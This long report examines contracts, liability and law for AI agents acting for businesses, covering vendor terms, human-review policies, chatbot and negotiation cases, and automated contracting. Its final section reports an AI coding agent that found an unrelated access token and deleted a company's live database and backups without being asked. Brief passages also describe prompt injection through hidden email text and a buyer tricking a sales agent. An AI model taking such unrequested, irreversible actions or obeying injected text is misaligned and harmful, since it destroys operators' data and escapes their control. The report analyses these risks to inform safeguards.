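Some of these limits are much easier to enforce than others. Ordinary software outside the AI model can add up the day's corrections and block any change to bank details. But the rule about disputes depends on the model recognising a dispute, and a supplier who writes "we were surprised by the deduction" may or may not be disputing it. A vendor can therefore reasonably promise that the agent will never change bank details, but can only promise a success rate for recognising disputes. The company could make the rule more reliable by requiring approval for every reply about an amount, but this would give the clerk more work.

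### Warranties and service levels

Many AI subscriptions offer the product "as is", without a warranty of its quality. Some software vendors promise that a product will work broadly as its documentation describes, but Mayer Brown reports that AI vendors resist even this because a model's output varies. The firm proposes extending the usual outsourcing warranty of professional and diligent work to the agents' work, as if people had done it. The vendor might also promise that the agents will comply with the law and, in all material respects, with the delegation schedule.

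The two promises would work differently for the manufacturer. If the agent changed a supplier's bank details, the manufacturer would only need to show that the agent had done so, because the schedule forbids it. If the agent misread a faint 1 as a 7 and made a £60 correction, it would have stayed within its authority, so the manufacturer would have to show that the work fell below a professional standard, and one misread digit probably would not be enough. Mayer Brown notes that vendors generally refuse to warrant perfect work, but may more readily promise that the agent will stay within its authority if the schedule is precise.

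Service levels measure performance over time. A subscription vendor typically promises that its platform will be available, say, 99.99% of the time, which allows about four minutes of downtime a month. An agent could meet that target while making expensive mistakes all month. Mayer Brown suggests measuring results instead, with targets such as processing 99% of invoices correctly against the purchase order and having fewer than 1% of autonomous actions lead to complaints.

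If the manufacturer receives 3,000 invoices a month, a 99% target allows 30 errors of any size. Counting complaints would not reliably catch the large errors, because suppliers are far more likely to complain about underpayment than overpayment. The company would do better to add a limit on the total value of errors and have its own staff check a random sample of invoices.

The contract should also require a large enough test before the agent goes live. Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026) recommends statistical testing against an agreed set of cases, because an agent that succeeds once may fail the next time. If the contract requires 99% accuracy and the company tests 100 invoices, allowing one error, an agent that is right only 97% of the time would still pass about one time in five. With 1,000 invoices and ten errors allowed, it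 would almost never pass.

When a vendor misses a service level, the customer usually gets a credit against its bill. If the manufacturer pays £2,000 a month and the credit is 10%, it gets £200, even if that month's errors cost it £6,000. Vendors may ask for credits to be the only remedy. A company that accepts this could have a demanding accuracy target but less protection than an ordinary warranty would give.

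### Indemnities, audits and data

An indemnity is a promise to cover the other party when an outsider makes a claim against it. In many subscriptions, the vendor covers only claims that its product infringes someone's intellectual property. Mayer Brown would extend the indemnity to outsiders' claims arising when an agent exceeds its authority. If the invoice agent breached the schedule by sending one supplier's prices to a competitor, and the supplier sued the manufacturer, the vendor would defend the case and pay.

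This kind of indemnity would not cover the manufacturer's own losses. If the agent overpays a supplier that then goes out of business, no outsider has a claim, so the manufacturer has to rely on the warranty, subject to any limit the contract places on damages.

The audit clause determines whether the company can prove any of this. Under a subscription, the company may get only a SOC 2 report, which is an auditor's review of the vendor's controls that the vendor gives to many customers. Mayer Brown would require the vendor to keep readable logs of the agents' decisions and let the customer inspect them. If a correction were disputed, the manufacturer could then see the original invoice, the order the agent compared it with, the change the agent made and any approval.

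The logs should record what happened, not just the agent's account of its reasons, which may be inaccurate. Mayer Brown's later paper lists prompts, the use of connected software and the model version among the records a customer should be able to see. It also recommends that access continue for a reasonable period after the contract ends, which would help if an overpayment were discovered at the end of the year.

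The last clause covers data. Some subscriptions give the vendor a broad, permanent licence to improve its service using any data that passes through the platform, which can include training models on it. Mayer Brown proposes that the customer own the inputs and outputs, and that the vendor need the customer's consent to train on either. The manufacturer's invoices reveal what it pays each supplier, and its clerk's corrections would make useful training examples. The manufacturer might agree to share the corrections in return for a better agent or a lower price.

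Customers' lawyers have written a more detailed starting point. *Customer Contracting Toolkit for B2B AI Services* (Bridge, Costales and colleagues, 2026), published in July through the Intellectual Property Owners Association, contains a model agreement drafted from the customer's side. Several of its authors work for large buyers of software, including Caterpillar and Capital One. On data, the agreement goes further than a ban on training, because its definition of improvements derived from the customer covers any gain in a model's performance that comes from the customer's patterns of use.

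The agreement's general definitions suit an advisory tool better than an agent because none of them covers actions. They define "outputs" as content, recommendations "or other results" that a model generates. That clearly includes a draft email, but it may not include a change to a supplier's record. A company using this agreement for an agent should define actions separately and state which clauses apply to them.

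### What vendors' standard terms offer

Vendors' published terms are much closer to the subscription model. The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* with summaries of OpenAI's and Microsoft's terms from the trade publication Reworked.

| Vendor | Who is responsible for use | Promise of accuracy | Limit on damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The customer decides whether outputs suit its purpose and where people should review them, and is responsible for all activity under its account | None; supplied "as is" | Fees paid in the previous 12 months |
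| OpenAI | The customer, for how it acts on outputs | None; supplied "as is" | Typically 12 months' fees |
| Microsoft | The user, for how it uses the outputs of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant | None, and no guarantee that outputs are suitable for decisions | Typically 12 months' fees |

Suppose the manufacturer had bought its agent on Anthropic's terms for £24,000 a year, and the agent overpaid suppliers by £150,000. The company recovers £60,000 from the suppliers, leaving a loss of £90,000. It could claim at most £24,000 from the vendor. It might get nothing, because a vendor that promised no particular level of accuracy does not breach the contract when its agent makes mistakes.

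Anthropic agrees to defend paying customers against claims that their use of its services infringes intellectual property. That protection does not apply to the extent that a claim arises from combining the service with someone else's technology, such as the accounting software an invoice agent has to work with. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* also limit its liability for services in beta to $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is lower.

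Some terms deal with agents' actions directly. Splunk, whose software monitors companies' IT systems, makes customers mainly responsible for reviewing and approving AI-generated actions, according to *How Vendors Deflect Liability for AI Risk*, a post on the blog of PromptArmor, itself a vendor. Customers also appear to indemnify Splunk against claims that arise because they misconfigured the software or failed to supervise it. Mayer Brown's proposed indemnity would mostly have the vendor indemnify the customer. OpenAI's business agreement has an express no-agency clause, according to a survey of vendors' terms by Loyal Agents. Such clauses generally deny that one party is the other's legal agent, which makes it harder for a customer to claim the loyalty that a human agent would owe it.

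Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (9 November 2026) reports that one provider's updated commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" when the provider's AI makes a mistake. The law firm's opening summary describes the provider only as one of the biggest builders of agents, which is too vague to identify the terms. The two quoted words also don't show how much the clause covers. It might apply only to outputs that a customer chooses to use, or to everything an agent does.

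Anthropic's terms have a similar title, but their clauses on outputs, account activity and liability do not contain the phrase. Dickinson Wright's report is therefore weak evidence about Anthropic or any other named vendor. The phrase might make little difference to the manufacturer's £90,000 loss, because a customer with no warranty and a low limit on damages already bears most of the cost of an agent's mistakes.

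A customer can also be bound by the terms of a model developer it has never dealt with. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* reproduces a clause from three software agreements in which the customer accepts the "most current version" of Anthropic's commercial terms. Anthropic can change those terms on 30 days' notice, so the customer is agreeing to future terms it cannot yet read. DataRobot's *AI Policy* (2026) similarly passes on the terms of several model developers. The manufacturer should check whether its agent vendor's contract includes a clause like this, and whether the contract or the developer's terms prevail if they conflict.

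### The vendors' case

Vendors have good reasons to resist some of what customers want. If the manufacturer mistakenly sets the agent's daily limit at £10,000, or gives it a supplier list with old addresses, the agent could follow its instructions perfectly and still cause a loss. The vendor may not have seen the setting or the list, in which case it could not have priced the risk.

Customers sometimes choose to limit what the vendor can see. Mayer Brown notes that companies' privacy and security rules favour versions of AI products that keep data inside the companies' own systems. Customers can also use Anthropic's models through Amazon's and Google's cloud services, where Anthropic generally cannot access their inputs or outputs. The exception is for models that Anthropic designates as "Covered Models", where it may keep and review data about their use for safety. Even then, it could miss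 a wrong invoice correction because it would not know what the manufacturer had agreed with its supplier.

Mayer Brown accepts that a vendor's indemnity might exclude harm caused by the customer's misconfiguration or faulty data, or by actions that the agent escalated and a person at the customer explicitly approved. These exclusions follow from what each side controls, but each needs careful drafting. For example, if the vendor's engineers entered the wrong daily limit during installation, the vendor should bear the loss.

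Faulty data is harder to define when outsiders can write to the agent. A fraudster might email the invoice agent with hidden text telling it to send him another supplier's payment history. Placing text where an AI system will read it as an instruction is called prompt injection. The email arrives through the manufacturer's inbox, but the manufacturer did not write it and may have had no chance to check it. Bridge and colleagues list prompt injection as an AI security incident. A contract that also lists it, and makes one party responsible for defending against it, would leave less room to argue that the email was just bad customer data.

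The exclusion for approved actions could shift substantial risk to the customer. Suppose the invoice agent asks a clerk to approve 200 corrections a month, and ten are wrong. If the clerk caught 44% of errors, like the experts in the teaching-video experiment, he or she would approve five or six of the wrong corrections, and the vendor's indemnity would not cover them. A vendor could also reduce its liability by making the agent ask for approval more often. The manufacturer could limit the exclusion to cases in which the agent showed the clerk the invoice, the order and its reason for stopping.

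An agent vendor that promises the manufacturer 99% accuracy may be buying its model from a developer that does not guarantee any level of accuracy. If a change to the model causes errors, the vendor has to compensate its customer and may recover little from the developer. Mayer Brown describes a similar problem for integrators, the firms that companies hire to build agents from several suppliers' products. Integrators resist guaranteeing tools they do not control.

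### When the vendor requires human review

A vendor can also limit what its customers hand over to AI. The version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* that took effect on 12 November 2026 requires human review when customers use the company's models to make recommendations about individuals in 11 high-risk areas, including insurance, employment, credit and access to healthcare. The commercial terms incorporate the policy, so it binds customers as part of the contract.

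A qualified person must "meaningfully review" such a recommendation before anyone uses it to carry out a decision or gives it as advice to an individual who might rely on it. The reviewer needs training or experience in the field, any licence the law requires, and the authority to change the result. The reviewer remains responsible for its accuracy. The customer must also tell the individual that AI helped produce the advice or decision.

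The new version of Anthropic's usage policy appears to widen the scope of its high-risk requirements, though Anthropic described it as a clarification, according to Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* (2026). Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update* (2025) applied the requirements to outputs that consumers see and not to dealings between businesses. They now apply to anyone who uses Anthropic's products to make a high-risk recommendation. An employer that ranks job applicants with an Anthropic model therefore has to provide human review even if no applicant sees the ranking. If its recruiter reads only the top of the ranking, the employer would struggle to show that anyone had meaningfully reviewed the rest.

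The rule lets an insurer use the system without human review to pay a claim or approve care that a clinician has ordered. A person must review any refusal or partial approval. This puts human attention where a mistake would hurt the individual most. The insurer bears the cost of wrong approvals, so it already has a reason to look for them.

The manufacturer's invoice agent largely falls outside the requirement, because Anthropic exempts business operations that do not advise or decide about a specific individual, as well as carrying out a decision that a person has already made. But the agent might need a reviewer if the company also let it cut a freelancer's pay or judge her performance, since Anthropic lists both under employment. A separate rule requires agents that communicate directly with external users to disclose that they are AI. That rule may be meant only for consumer products,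 but the manufacturer would be wise to have its agent tell suppliers that it is AI.

Anthropic can monitor use and suspend customers who break the policy. But it can see at most its model's inputs and outputs, which won't reliably show whether a reviewer spent ten minutes or two seconds on a case. Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026) calls the policy a step in a positive direction but questions how Anthropic will enforce it and whether contract terms are enough without government regulation.

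The policy also affects who pays when something goes wrong, because the commercial terms require customers to defend Anthropic against outsiders' claims related to use that violates it. If an employer skipped the required review and a rejected applicant sued Anthropic, the employer would generally have to cover Anthropic's defence. This gives customers a financial reason to keep a person involved.

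### Paying by task or by result

The way a company pays for an agent can undermine the limits in its delegation schedule. With a flat subscription, the vendor earns the same whether the agent answers a supplier or passes the query to a clerk. Suppose the manufacturer instead pays £2 for every query the agent closes without help. If the schedule requires approval for 150 of the 1,000 monthly queries, the vendor earns £300 a month less by following it, and so has a reason to make the agent slower to recognise a dispute.

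The manufacturer could remove that incentive by paying £2 for each justified escalation as well. It could also withhold the fee when a supplier raises the same problem again within 30 days, so that the vendor gains nothing by closing queries too early. Paying for each corrected invoice would need a similar safeguard, because it would reward the vendor for unnecessary corrections.

Mayer Brown discusses payment mainly in contracts with integrators. An integrator paid for its time can start before anyone knows exactly what to build, but the customer bears the cost if the project overruns. A fixed fee encourages efficient work, but the integrator will charge extra for the risk and may argue about every change to the plan.

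The two sides can also share the benefit of a result. In one of Mayer Brown's examples, each second cut from the average time of a process is worth $100 a month to the company, which pays the integrator $50 of that as a bonus. Suppose the integrator removes a check that takes 20 seconds. The company gains $2,000 a month and pays a $1,000 bonus. If errors the check would have caught cost $1,500 a month, the company loses $500 a month while the integrator still earns its bonus. A contract could prevent this by deducting the cost of errors before calculating the bonus.

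The parties also have to agree on a baseline and a source of data, which is difficult. Invoices might move faster because the agent improved, or because the manufacturer bought less that month. The customer may also have to change its own procedures before the agent can save any time. Mayer Brown recommends writing these dependencies into the contract, along with the events that would require a new baseline.

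Low prices can also reduce the customer's protection. At £2 a query, the manufacturer pays £24,000 a year, so a liability limit of 12 months' fees would cap its claim at £24,000. Because the potential loss depends on the value of the invoices, a lower price would reduce the cap but not the loss.

### What companies actually sign

There is little evidence about signed contracts because companies usually keep them confidential. Published terms show only what a vendor first offers. A large customer may negotiate better terms, while a small company that clicks "accept" probably gets the standard ones. The three agreements in Law Insider's collection show that some vendors pass on Anthropic's terms, but three are too few to show how common this is.

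Lawyers' published advice gives some indirect evidence of what customers negotiate. *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* (2026) describes intellectual property as one of the most actively negotiated areas of AI agreements. Standard terms on data can already be close to what Mayer Brown proposes. Anthropic's commercial terms, for example, give customers ownership of outputs and bar Anthropic from training on their content unless they opt in. Those terms offer no warranty of accuracy, however, so a customer's success in negotiating over data is a poor guide to whether it could get a promise about an agent's actions.

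Bridge and colleagues include fallback wording that a sophisticated vendor might accept, which suggests they do not expect customers to win every opening demand. In June 2026 Mayer Brown wrote that neither side could model the risk of integration projects well, and that arguments over liability might determine how deals are structured until market standards develop. The six clauses are therefore better read as a negotiating position than a description of common practice. A company that has to accept standard terms can still use the delegation schedule as an internal rule and build its limits into the agent's permissions, but it will bear most of the loss if those limits fail.

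## Agents that speak and bargain for a company

A delegation schedule binds the agent vendor and the customer organisation, but the shoppers and suppliers who deal with the agent have usually never seen it and know only what the agent tells them. General law therefore determines how far a company must honour what its software says. A well-known Canadian decision on this question concerned an airline's chatbot.

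### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for travel because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The reply linked to a page on the same website with the opposite rule, that the airline did not accept claims after travel.

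Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for C$794.98 and, five days later, a ticket home for C$845.38. The airline refused the refund. In February 2023 one of its employees conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline still did not pay, and Moffatt took the claim to the tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia.

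Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information on it, whether on a fixed page or in a chat. The airline also pointed out that the correct rule was one click away, but Rivers saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another.

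Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which requires that the company owed the customer a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that the customer reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. The tribunal awarded damages of C$650.88, the difference between the fares Moffatt paid and the bereavement fares. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. Damages for negligent misrepresentation compensate people for relying on a false statement and do not enforce a promise, but here they gave Moffatt the price the chatbot had described.

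The chatbot could not issue refunds or change fares. Like an advisory tool, it only gave information, but a customer with no reason to doubt its answer acted on it. No employee reviewed the answer before it created a legal obligation.

The Moffatt ruling has limited weight because it came from a small-claims tribunal. Business Law Today notes that it is not a court decision but treats it as a reminder that companies remain liable for their AI tools. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Air Canada also defended the case poorly, relying on contract terms it never gave the tribunal and offering no evidence about how the chatbot worked. A company that produced a clear term saying that only its published fare rules count would have a stronger defence, but it would still have to explain why customers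 should distrust its chatbot.

### Letting the agent issue the refund

Suppose an airline replaces a chatbot like this with an agent that can refund up to C$500 and update customers' accounts. A passenger writes to ask for a bereavement refund. The table shows the four steps in handling the request, each with a check that ordinary software can enforce whatever the AI model does.

| Step | What the agent does | What ordinary software enforces | What a mistake could do |
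|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Asks for the booking reference and a code that the airline emails to the passenger | Opens only that booking, and only after the right code | Show a stranger the passenger's travel plans |
| Policy lookup | Finds the bereavement rule and compares it with the travel dates | Supplies the same text that the website shows | Lead the agent to refuse a valid claim or accept an invalid one |
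| Action | Calculates the difference in fare and requests a refund | Blocks refunds above C$500, repeat refunds and payments to a new card | Send out money that the airline must then recover |
| Escalation | Passes the case to an employee with the conversation and documents | Alerts a manager if nobody replies within two days | Leave the passenger without an answer |

Moffatt's request would be difficult for this agent. Under the airline's written policy it should refuse, because the passenger has already travelled. But if the airline's chatbot had told the passenger to claim afterwards, the airline may owe the money anyway. Looking up the policy more accurately would not help, because the policy does not mention the chatbot's mistake. The airline could deal with this by sending an employee every case where a customer says the airline told them something different from the policy.

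Account changes can be riskier than refunds. A fraudster who persuades the agent to change the email address on an account will receive every later security code and can then pass the identity check as the customer. The C$500 limit doesn't prevent this. The airline could require confirmation from the old address or, if the customer has lost access to it, a phone call from an employee.

The airline pays for mistaken refunds, just as an insurer pays when it approves care by mistake, so it has a reason to look for them. A wrong refusal goes unnoticed unless the passenger complains, so the airline should also review a sample of refusals.

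### Klarna's customer service

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, has one of the longest public records of using an AI system in customer service. It launched an assistant built on OpenAI's models in February 2024. *Klarna*, a customer story on OpenAI's website, reports that in its first month the assistant held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, and did the equivalent work of 700 full-time staff. Customers resolved their problems in under two minutes, compared with 11 before, and repeat enquiries fell by 25%. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit in 2024.

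These figures measure the assistant's service better than its authority. Its tasks included managing refunds and returns, but OpenAI's page does not give the number of refunds the assistant issued without a person's approval, or the number it got wrong. If 700 people would have handled the 2.3 million conversations in a month, each would have dealt with about 150 every working day, which suggests that most were simple. Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, later gave "Hey, did I pay Klarna?" as a typical question.

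The mix of questions also affects the comparison behind Klarna's claim that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with its staff. If the assistant handles 90 easy questions that customers rate 4.5 out of 5 and ten hard ones that they rate 2, its average is 4.25. Staff who answer only hard questions and also average 4.25 would look no better, even though customers rate them far higher than the assistant on hard questions.

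It is also unclear how much the assistant saved. Fintech Takes reports that Klarna's customer service and operations costs fell from $287 million in 2022 to $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024, but doubts how much of this came from generative AI. The larger fall, in 2023, came before the assistant existed.

In May 2025 Klarna began recruiting people again. Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that customers should always be able to reach a person, and that Klarna was testing "an Uber-type of setup" in which staff log in and work remotely, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. He hoped these staff would eventually replace the few thousand human agents Klarna used through outsourcing firms. Gizmodo's *Klarna Hiring Back Human Help After Going All In on AI* quotes him as saying that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result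 was lower quality. The pilot had only two workers at the time, according to Mezha's *Шведська фінтех-компанія Klarna заявляла, що ШІ замінить службу підтримки*, a Ukrainian account of the interview.

That September, Siemiatkowski repeated the admission, saying that Klarna had "probably over indexed" on using AI to cut costs and had spent six months correcting course (Reuters, *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots*, 2025). But Klarna kept the assistant, which by November was doing the work of 853 full-time staff and had saved $60 million, according to company figures in CX Dive (2025). Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CX Dive that customers had complained that the assistant gave generic answers and could not handle complicated questions.

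Customer service and operations cost Klarna $50 million in the third quarter of 2025, up 19% from $42 million a year earlier. The assistant may still have saved $60 million, because revenue grew by 26% over the same period and Klarna might have spent more without it. But the saving depends on an estimate of what Klarna would have paid people to do the work, and outsiders cannot check that estimate.

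By February 2026, Klarna was using its assistant for easy questions and intended human help to be a "VIP experience", according to CX Dive's report on a podcast interview. Klarna recruits some of its human agents from its customers, and Siemiatkowski said satisfaction with them was "through the roof". He also said nobody lost their job when Klarna introduced the assistant, because the people it replaced worked for outsourcing firms and moved to other clients. By his account, Klarna largely replaced outsourced staff with a model from another supplier.

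The published evidence on Klarna's change of course, often described as a failure of AI agents, concerns poor answers to difficult questions. None of these accounts reports a wave of wrong refunds. The case shows that a company can delegate too many kinds of conversation even if each action stays within its financial limits. A customer with a complicated dispute needs someone who can decide whether to make an exception, but the company may count the conversation as resolved after a quick, polite reply that restates the policy.

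Klarna is now giving AI more authority elsewhere. On 17 November 2026 it announced a personal assistant that shops, makes bookings and handles returns for customers through WhatsApp and iMessage. So far, a small group of people is using it. Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* says that the assistant drafts email replies for the customer's approval, but does not say what approval a purchase needs. The Paypers' *Klarna launches AI assistant for shopping* says that the customer makes the final decisions. The assistant acts for the shopper, but Klarna also earns money from the shops, so a customer who asks for the best price will want to know whether that income affects the answer.

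### Walmart's bargaining software

Customer service agents mostly apply terms that a company has already set, but Walmart has used software since 2021 to negotiate new terms with suppliers. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (Harvard Business Review, 2022), by Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues, gives the fullest account of how this started. DeWitt ran the project at Walmart International, so the article is partly an insider's report.

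Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers, and about 20% of them had signed standard terms, often without negotiation. Hiring more buyers to negotiate with these small suppliers would have cost more than it gained. In 2019 Walmart licensed a chatbot from Pactum, an agent vendor, and in January 2021 it began a three-month pilot of the chatbot in Canada.

Five Walmart buyers worked on the pilot with the company's finance, treasury and legal departments. Walmart limited the negotiations to equipment and services for its own use, such as shopping carts and fleet services, so a bad deal would not leave its shelves empty. It chose suppliers that it had already approved, where it had accurate payment data and a clear chance of better terms. The buyers also favoured suppliers that would welcome a negotiation. Walmart invited about 100 suppliers, and 89 accepted.

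The buyers then defined what the chatbot could trade. Walmart wanted a discount for paying early, or more time to pay. In return, the chatbot could offer suppliers 30, 60 or 90 days' notice before Walmart ended a contract, which Walmart could otherwise end immediately. It could also offer some suppliers a chance to sell more in exchange for lower prices.

To set those limits, a buyer must value each concession. Suppose a supplier sells Walmart $1 million of carts a year and agrees to wait 35 days for payment instead of ten. At an interest rate of 6%, holding the money for 25 more days is worth about $4,100 a year to Walmart. The buyer must decide whether that is worth accepting a 60-day notice period, which could be expensive if Walmart wants to leave quickly. A human negotiator can weigh this during the conversation, but Walmart had to decide in advance on every combination the chatbot might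 accept.

Most of the approval therefore came before the bargaining. Buyers wrote the scenarios, and lawyers made sure the script and resulting contract met Walmart's standards. The article does not describe a buyer signing each deal within those limits. Pactum's current product page, *Capture savings*, more explicitly describes the same arrangement, in which customers set the rules and thresholds before launch and anything outside them goes to the customer's team.

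The chatbot reached agreement with 64% of the 89 suppliers, against a target of 20%. Negotiations took an average of 11 days. Walmart saved an average of 1.5% on the spending it negotiated and extended its payment terms to an average of 35 days. Walmart later improved the scripts and expanded the chatbot's use to the United States, Chile and South Africa. The chatbot then settled with 68% of suppliers and saved 3% on average.

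Walmart chose suppliers that were likely to settle, so the software would probably reach agreement with fewer than 64% of suppliers in general. The savings are easier to accept at face value because Walmart would not otherwise have negotiated with most of these companies. The realistic alternative was its standard terms, not terms negotiated by a skilled buyer.

In interviews after the pilot, Walmart found that 83% of suppliers whose negotiations had succeeded thought the system was easy to use. A later Pactum press release omits the restriction to successful negotiations. PYMNTS's *Walmart Reportedly Finds 75% of Vendors Prefer Negotiating With Chatbot* summarises the release as saying that 83% of suppliers find the chatbot easy to use. Some suppliers in the pilot wanted to negotiate in person, and others disliked being unable to go back to an earlier step. MIT Sloan Management Review's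 *Procurement in the Age of Automation* adds that companies bidding for new business often suspect that buyers use automated negotiations only to push down their current suppliers' prices.

Suppliers could not go back because the early system led them through a structured script. The script was frustrating at times, but it made an unauthorised concession unlikely. A system that writes its own replies can respond better to an unusual proposal, but it could also agree to something that no buyer considered.

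Pactum has since added language models, apparently with some caution. The models analyse a purchase request and earlier requests of the same type but do not write new clauses, according to Human Progress' *Contract Negotiation Bots Could Soon Be on Both Sides of the Table*. Walmart now automates more kinds of deal. MIT Center for Transportation and Logistics' *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* reports that the company uses AI to agree replenishment terms for frequently purchased, low-margin items without human approval. Systems at this stage draw on current stock levels, supplier history and market data, but still work within limits. At the shipping company Maersk, AI negotiates with suppliers, but a human expert approves the final agreement.

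Removing that last approval makes the most sense when each deal is small and the company makes many of them. If a buyer spends half an hour checking a deal that saves $50, the buyer's time costs about as much as the deal saves. But unlike a contract for carts, replenishment deals affect what Walmart can sell, and a faulty stock forecast could distort hundreds of negotiations at once.

### When an automated deal is binding

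A supplier's sales manager who accepts an offer from Walmart's chatbot needs to know whether she has a contract. US law settled the basic question before language models existed, in the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999). Every state except New York has adopted this model statute, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

Minnesota Statutes' *Automated Transactions* is one state's version of the central rules on contracts made through software. A person can form a contract with an "electronic agent", for example by clicking "accept" when she is free to refuse and has reason to know that the click will complete the deal. Two electronic agents can also form a contract with each other, even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. Ordinary contract law determines the terms, so the statute does not release a company from a bad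 bargain or make a deal enforceable if it would fail for some other reason.

Countries outside the United States can draw on a newer text from UNCITRAL, the UN's trade-law commission. The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) was endorsed by the General Assembly in December 2024, but it has no legal force until a country enacts it. It goes further than the US statute on responsibility for software that behaves unexpectedly. The parties to a contract can agree on a procedure for deciding to whom the software's action is attributed. Otherwise, Article 7 attributes it to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". That person cannot disown the action solely because the outcome was unexpected.

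Walmart would ordinarily be the user, even though Pactum built the software. A supplier would not need to know which company wrote the code or trained the model. Klarna's new shopping assistant is a harder case, because Klarna and the shopper could each claim that the other was using it to make the purchase.

The US statute's term "electronic agent" can be misleading. In law, an agent is a person or company that agrees to act for someone else and owes them duties such as loyalty. Software cannot agree to anything or owe a duty, so the law usually treats it as an instrument of whoever uses it, like a printed price list. Rivers reasoned similarly when he treated Air Canada's chatbot as part of its website. Judge Lin's ruling in the Workday case is consistent with this, because the possible agent there was the company, not its software.

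The distinction matters most when software exceeds its limits. A company can sometimes avoid a deal by showing that the employee who made it lacked authority. But the deal generally still binds the company if its own conduct led the other side reasonably to believe the employee had authority, which lawyers call apparent authority. If software is only an instrument, its messages count as the company's own, and there is no separate person whose authority the company can deny. Agency law may still be a useful analogy, because apparent authority depends on what the other side could reasonably have believed, but it gives a company little help with limits it kept private.

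### A discount beyond the limit

A kitchen supplier lets its sales agent offer discounts of up to 10%. A restaurant chain asks about ovens with a list price of £40,000, and the agent offers 25% off to close the sale. The restaurant's buyer accepts, and the supplier's system confirms the order at £30,000, although the lowest price the supplier had authorised was £36,000.

The supplier probably has to sell at £30,000. Under the US statute, the lack of human review does not prevent a contract. Under UNCITRAL's model law, the offer is the supplier's, and the supplier cannot disown it just because the discount was a surprise. Treating the software as an instrument leads to the same answer. Treating it like a salesman would too, because a 25% discount is believable and the buyer had no way to know about the limit.

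The result could change if the agent offered 95% off. A professional buyer who sees £40,000 of ovens for £2,000 should suspect a mistake, and contract law often prevents one side from taking advantage of an error it knew about. A separate article of the model law broadly stops the other side from relying on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected, if the other side knew or should have known this. A 60% discount would be harder to judge. The buyer might think the supplier was clearing old stock, so the outcome could depend on earlier prices and any reason the agent gave for the discount.

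The buyer's claim would be much weaker if he had used prompt injection to make the agent approve the 25% discount than if he had simply asked for a better price. He would have known that the supplier had not intended to offer the discount.

These rules become harder to apply when the restaurant also uses an agent. Its software might accept a 95% discount in less than a second, before anyone at the restaurant sees the price or knows about the mistake. A court could ask what the restaurant's staff expected when they set up the software, or what a sensible buyer would have noticed, and the two questions may have different answers.

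The supplier can reduce the uncertainty by telling buyers about the limit. A framework contract could say that discounts above 10% take effect only when the sales manager confirms them in writing. The model law respects such procedures, and a buyer who had signed the contract could hardly claim to have relied on the agent alone. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) may provide standard wording for companies that contract through automated systems. The version of 28 May 2026 is a working draft that the European Law Institute has not approved.

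A better safeguard is an ordering system that rejects any discount above 10%. But the agent could still write "25% off" in a message while that system charges £36,000. If the restaurant had turned down a rival's offer because of that message, it might claim for misrepresentation, as Moffatt did, even if no contract existed at the lower price. The supplier therefore needs to check prices in the agent's messages as well as in its orders.

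## An agent with access to live systems: the PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the database's backups too. The next morning, people arrived to collect their rental cars, and the businesses had no record of who they were.

Most of the details come from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a long post on X by the company's founder, Jer Crane. He wrote it on the Saturday, during the outage, and blamed two of his suppliers, so it is not a neutral account.

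Four companies had a part in the deletion. PocketOS, the customer organisation, used Cursor, a coding agent from a vendor of the same name. The agent ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, which hosted PocketOS's software and data, had not supplied the agent, but its systems carried out the agent's command. An agent's supply chain therefore includes the operator of every system the agent can log in to, whether or not that operator knows about the agent.

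### From a login problem to a deleted database

The agent was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the software where developers test changes before customers see them. During what Crane calls a routine task, it ran into a credential mismatch, meaning roughly that a key or password was not the one the system required. A developer would normally look up the right one or ask a colleague. The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a block of storage on Railway's servers, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

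To reach Railway, the agent searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains for PocketOS's services, but it gave full access to the company's Railway account, including permission to delete storage.

The agent then sent Railway's API one request containing the token, the command to delete a volume and the volume's ID. Railway's server accepted the token and deleted the volume immediately.

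That volume held the live database. Neither Crane's post nor Railway's account makes clear how a job in the test system came to affect it. The agent later wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only the test system, and had not checked whether the test and live systems shared a volume ID. PocketOS may have used one volume for both, or the agent may have picked the wrong volume.

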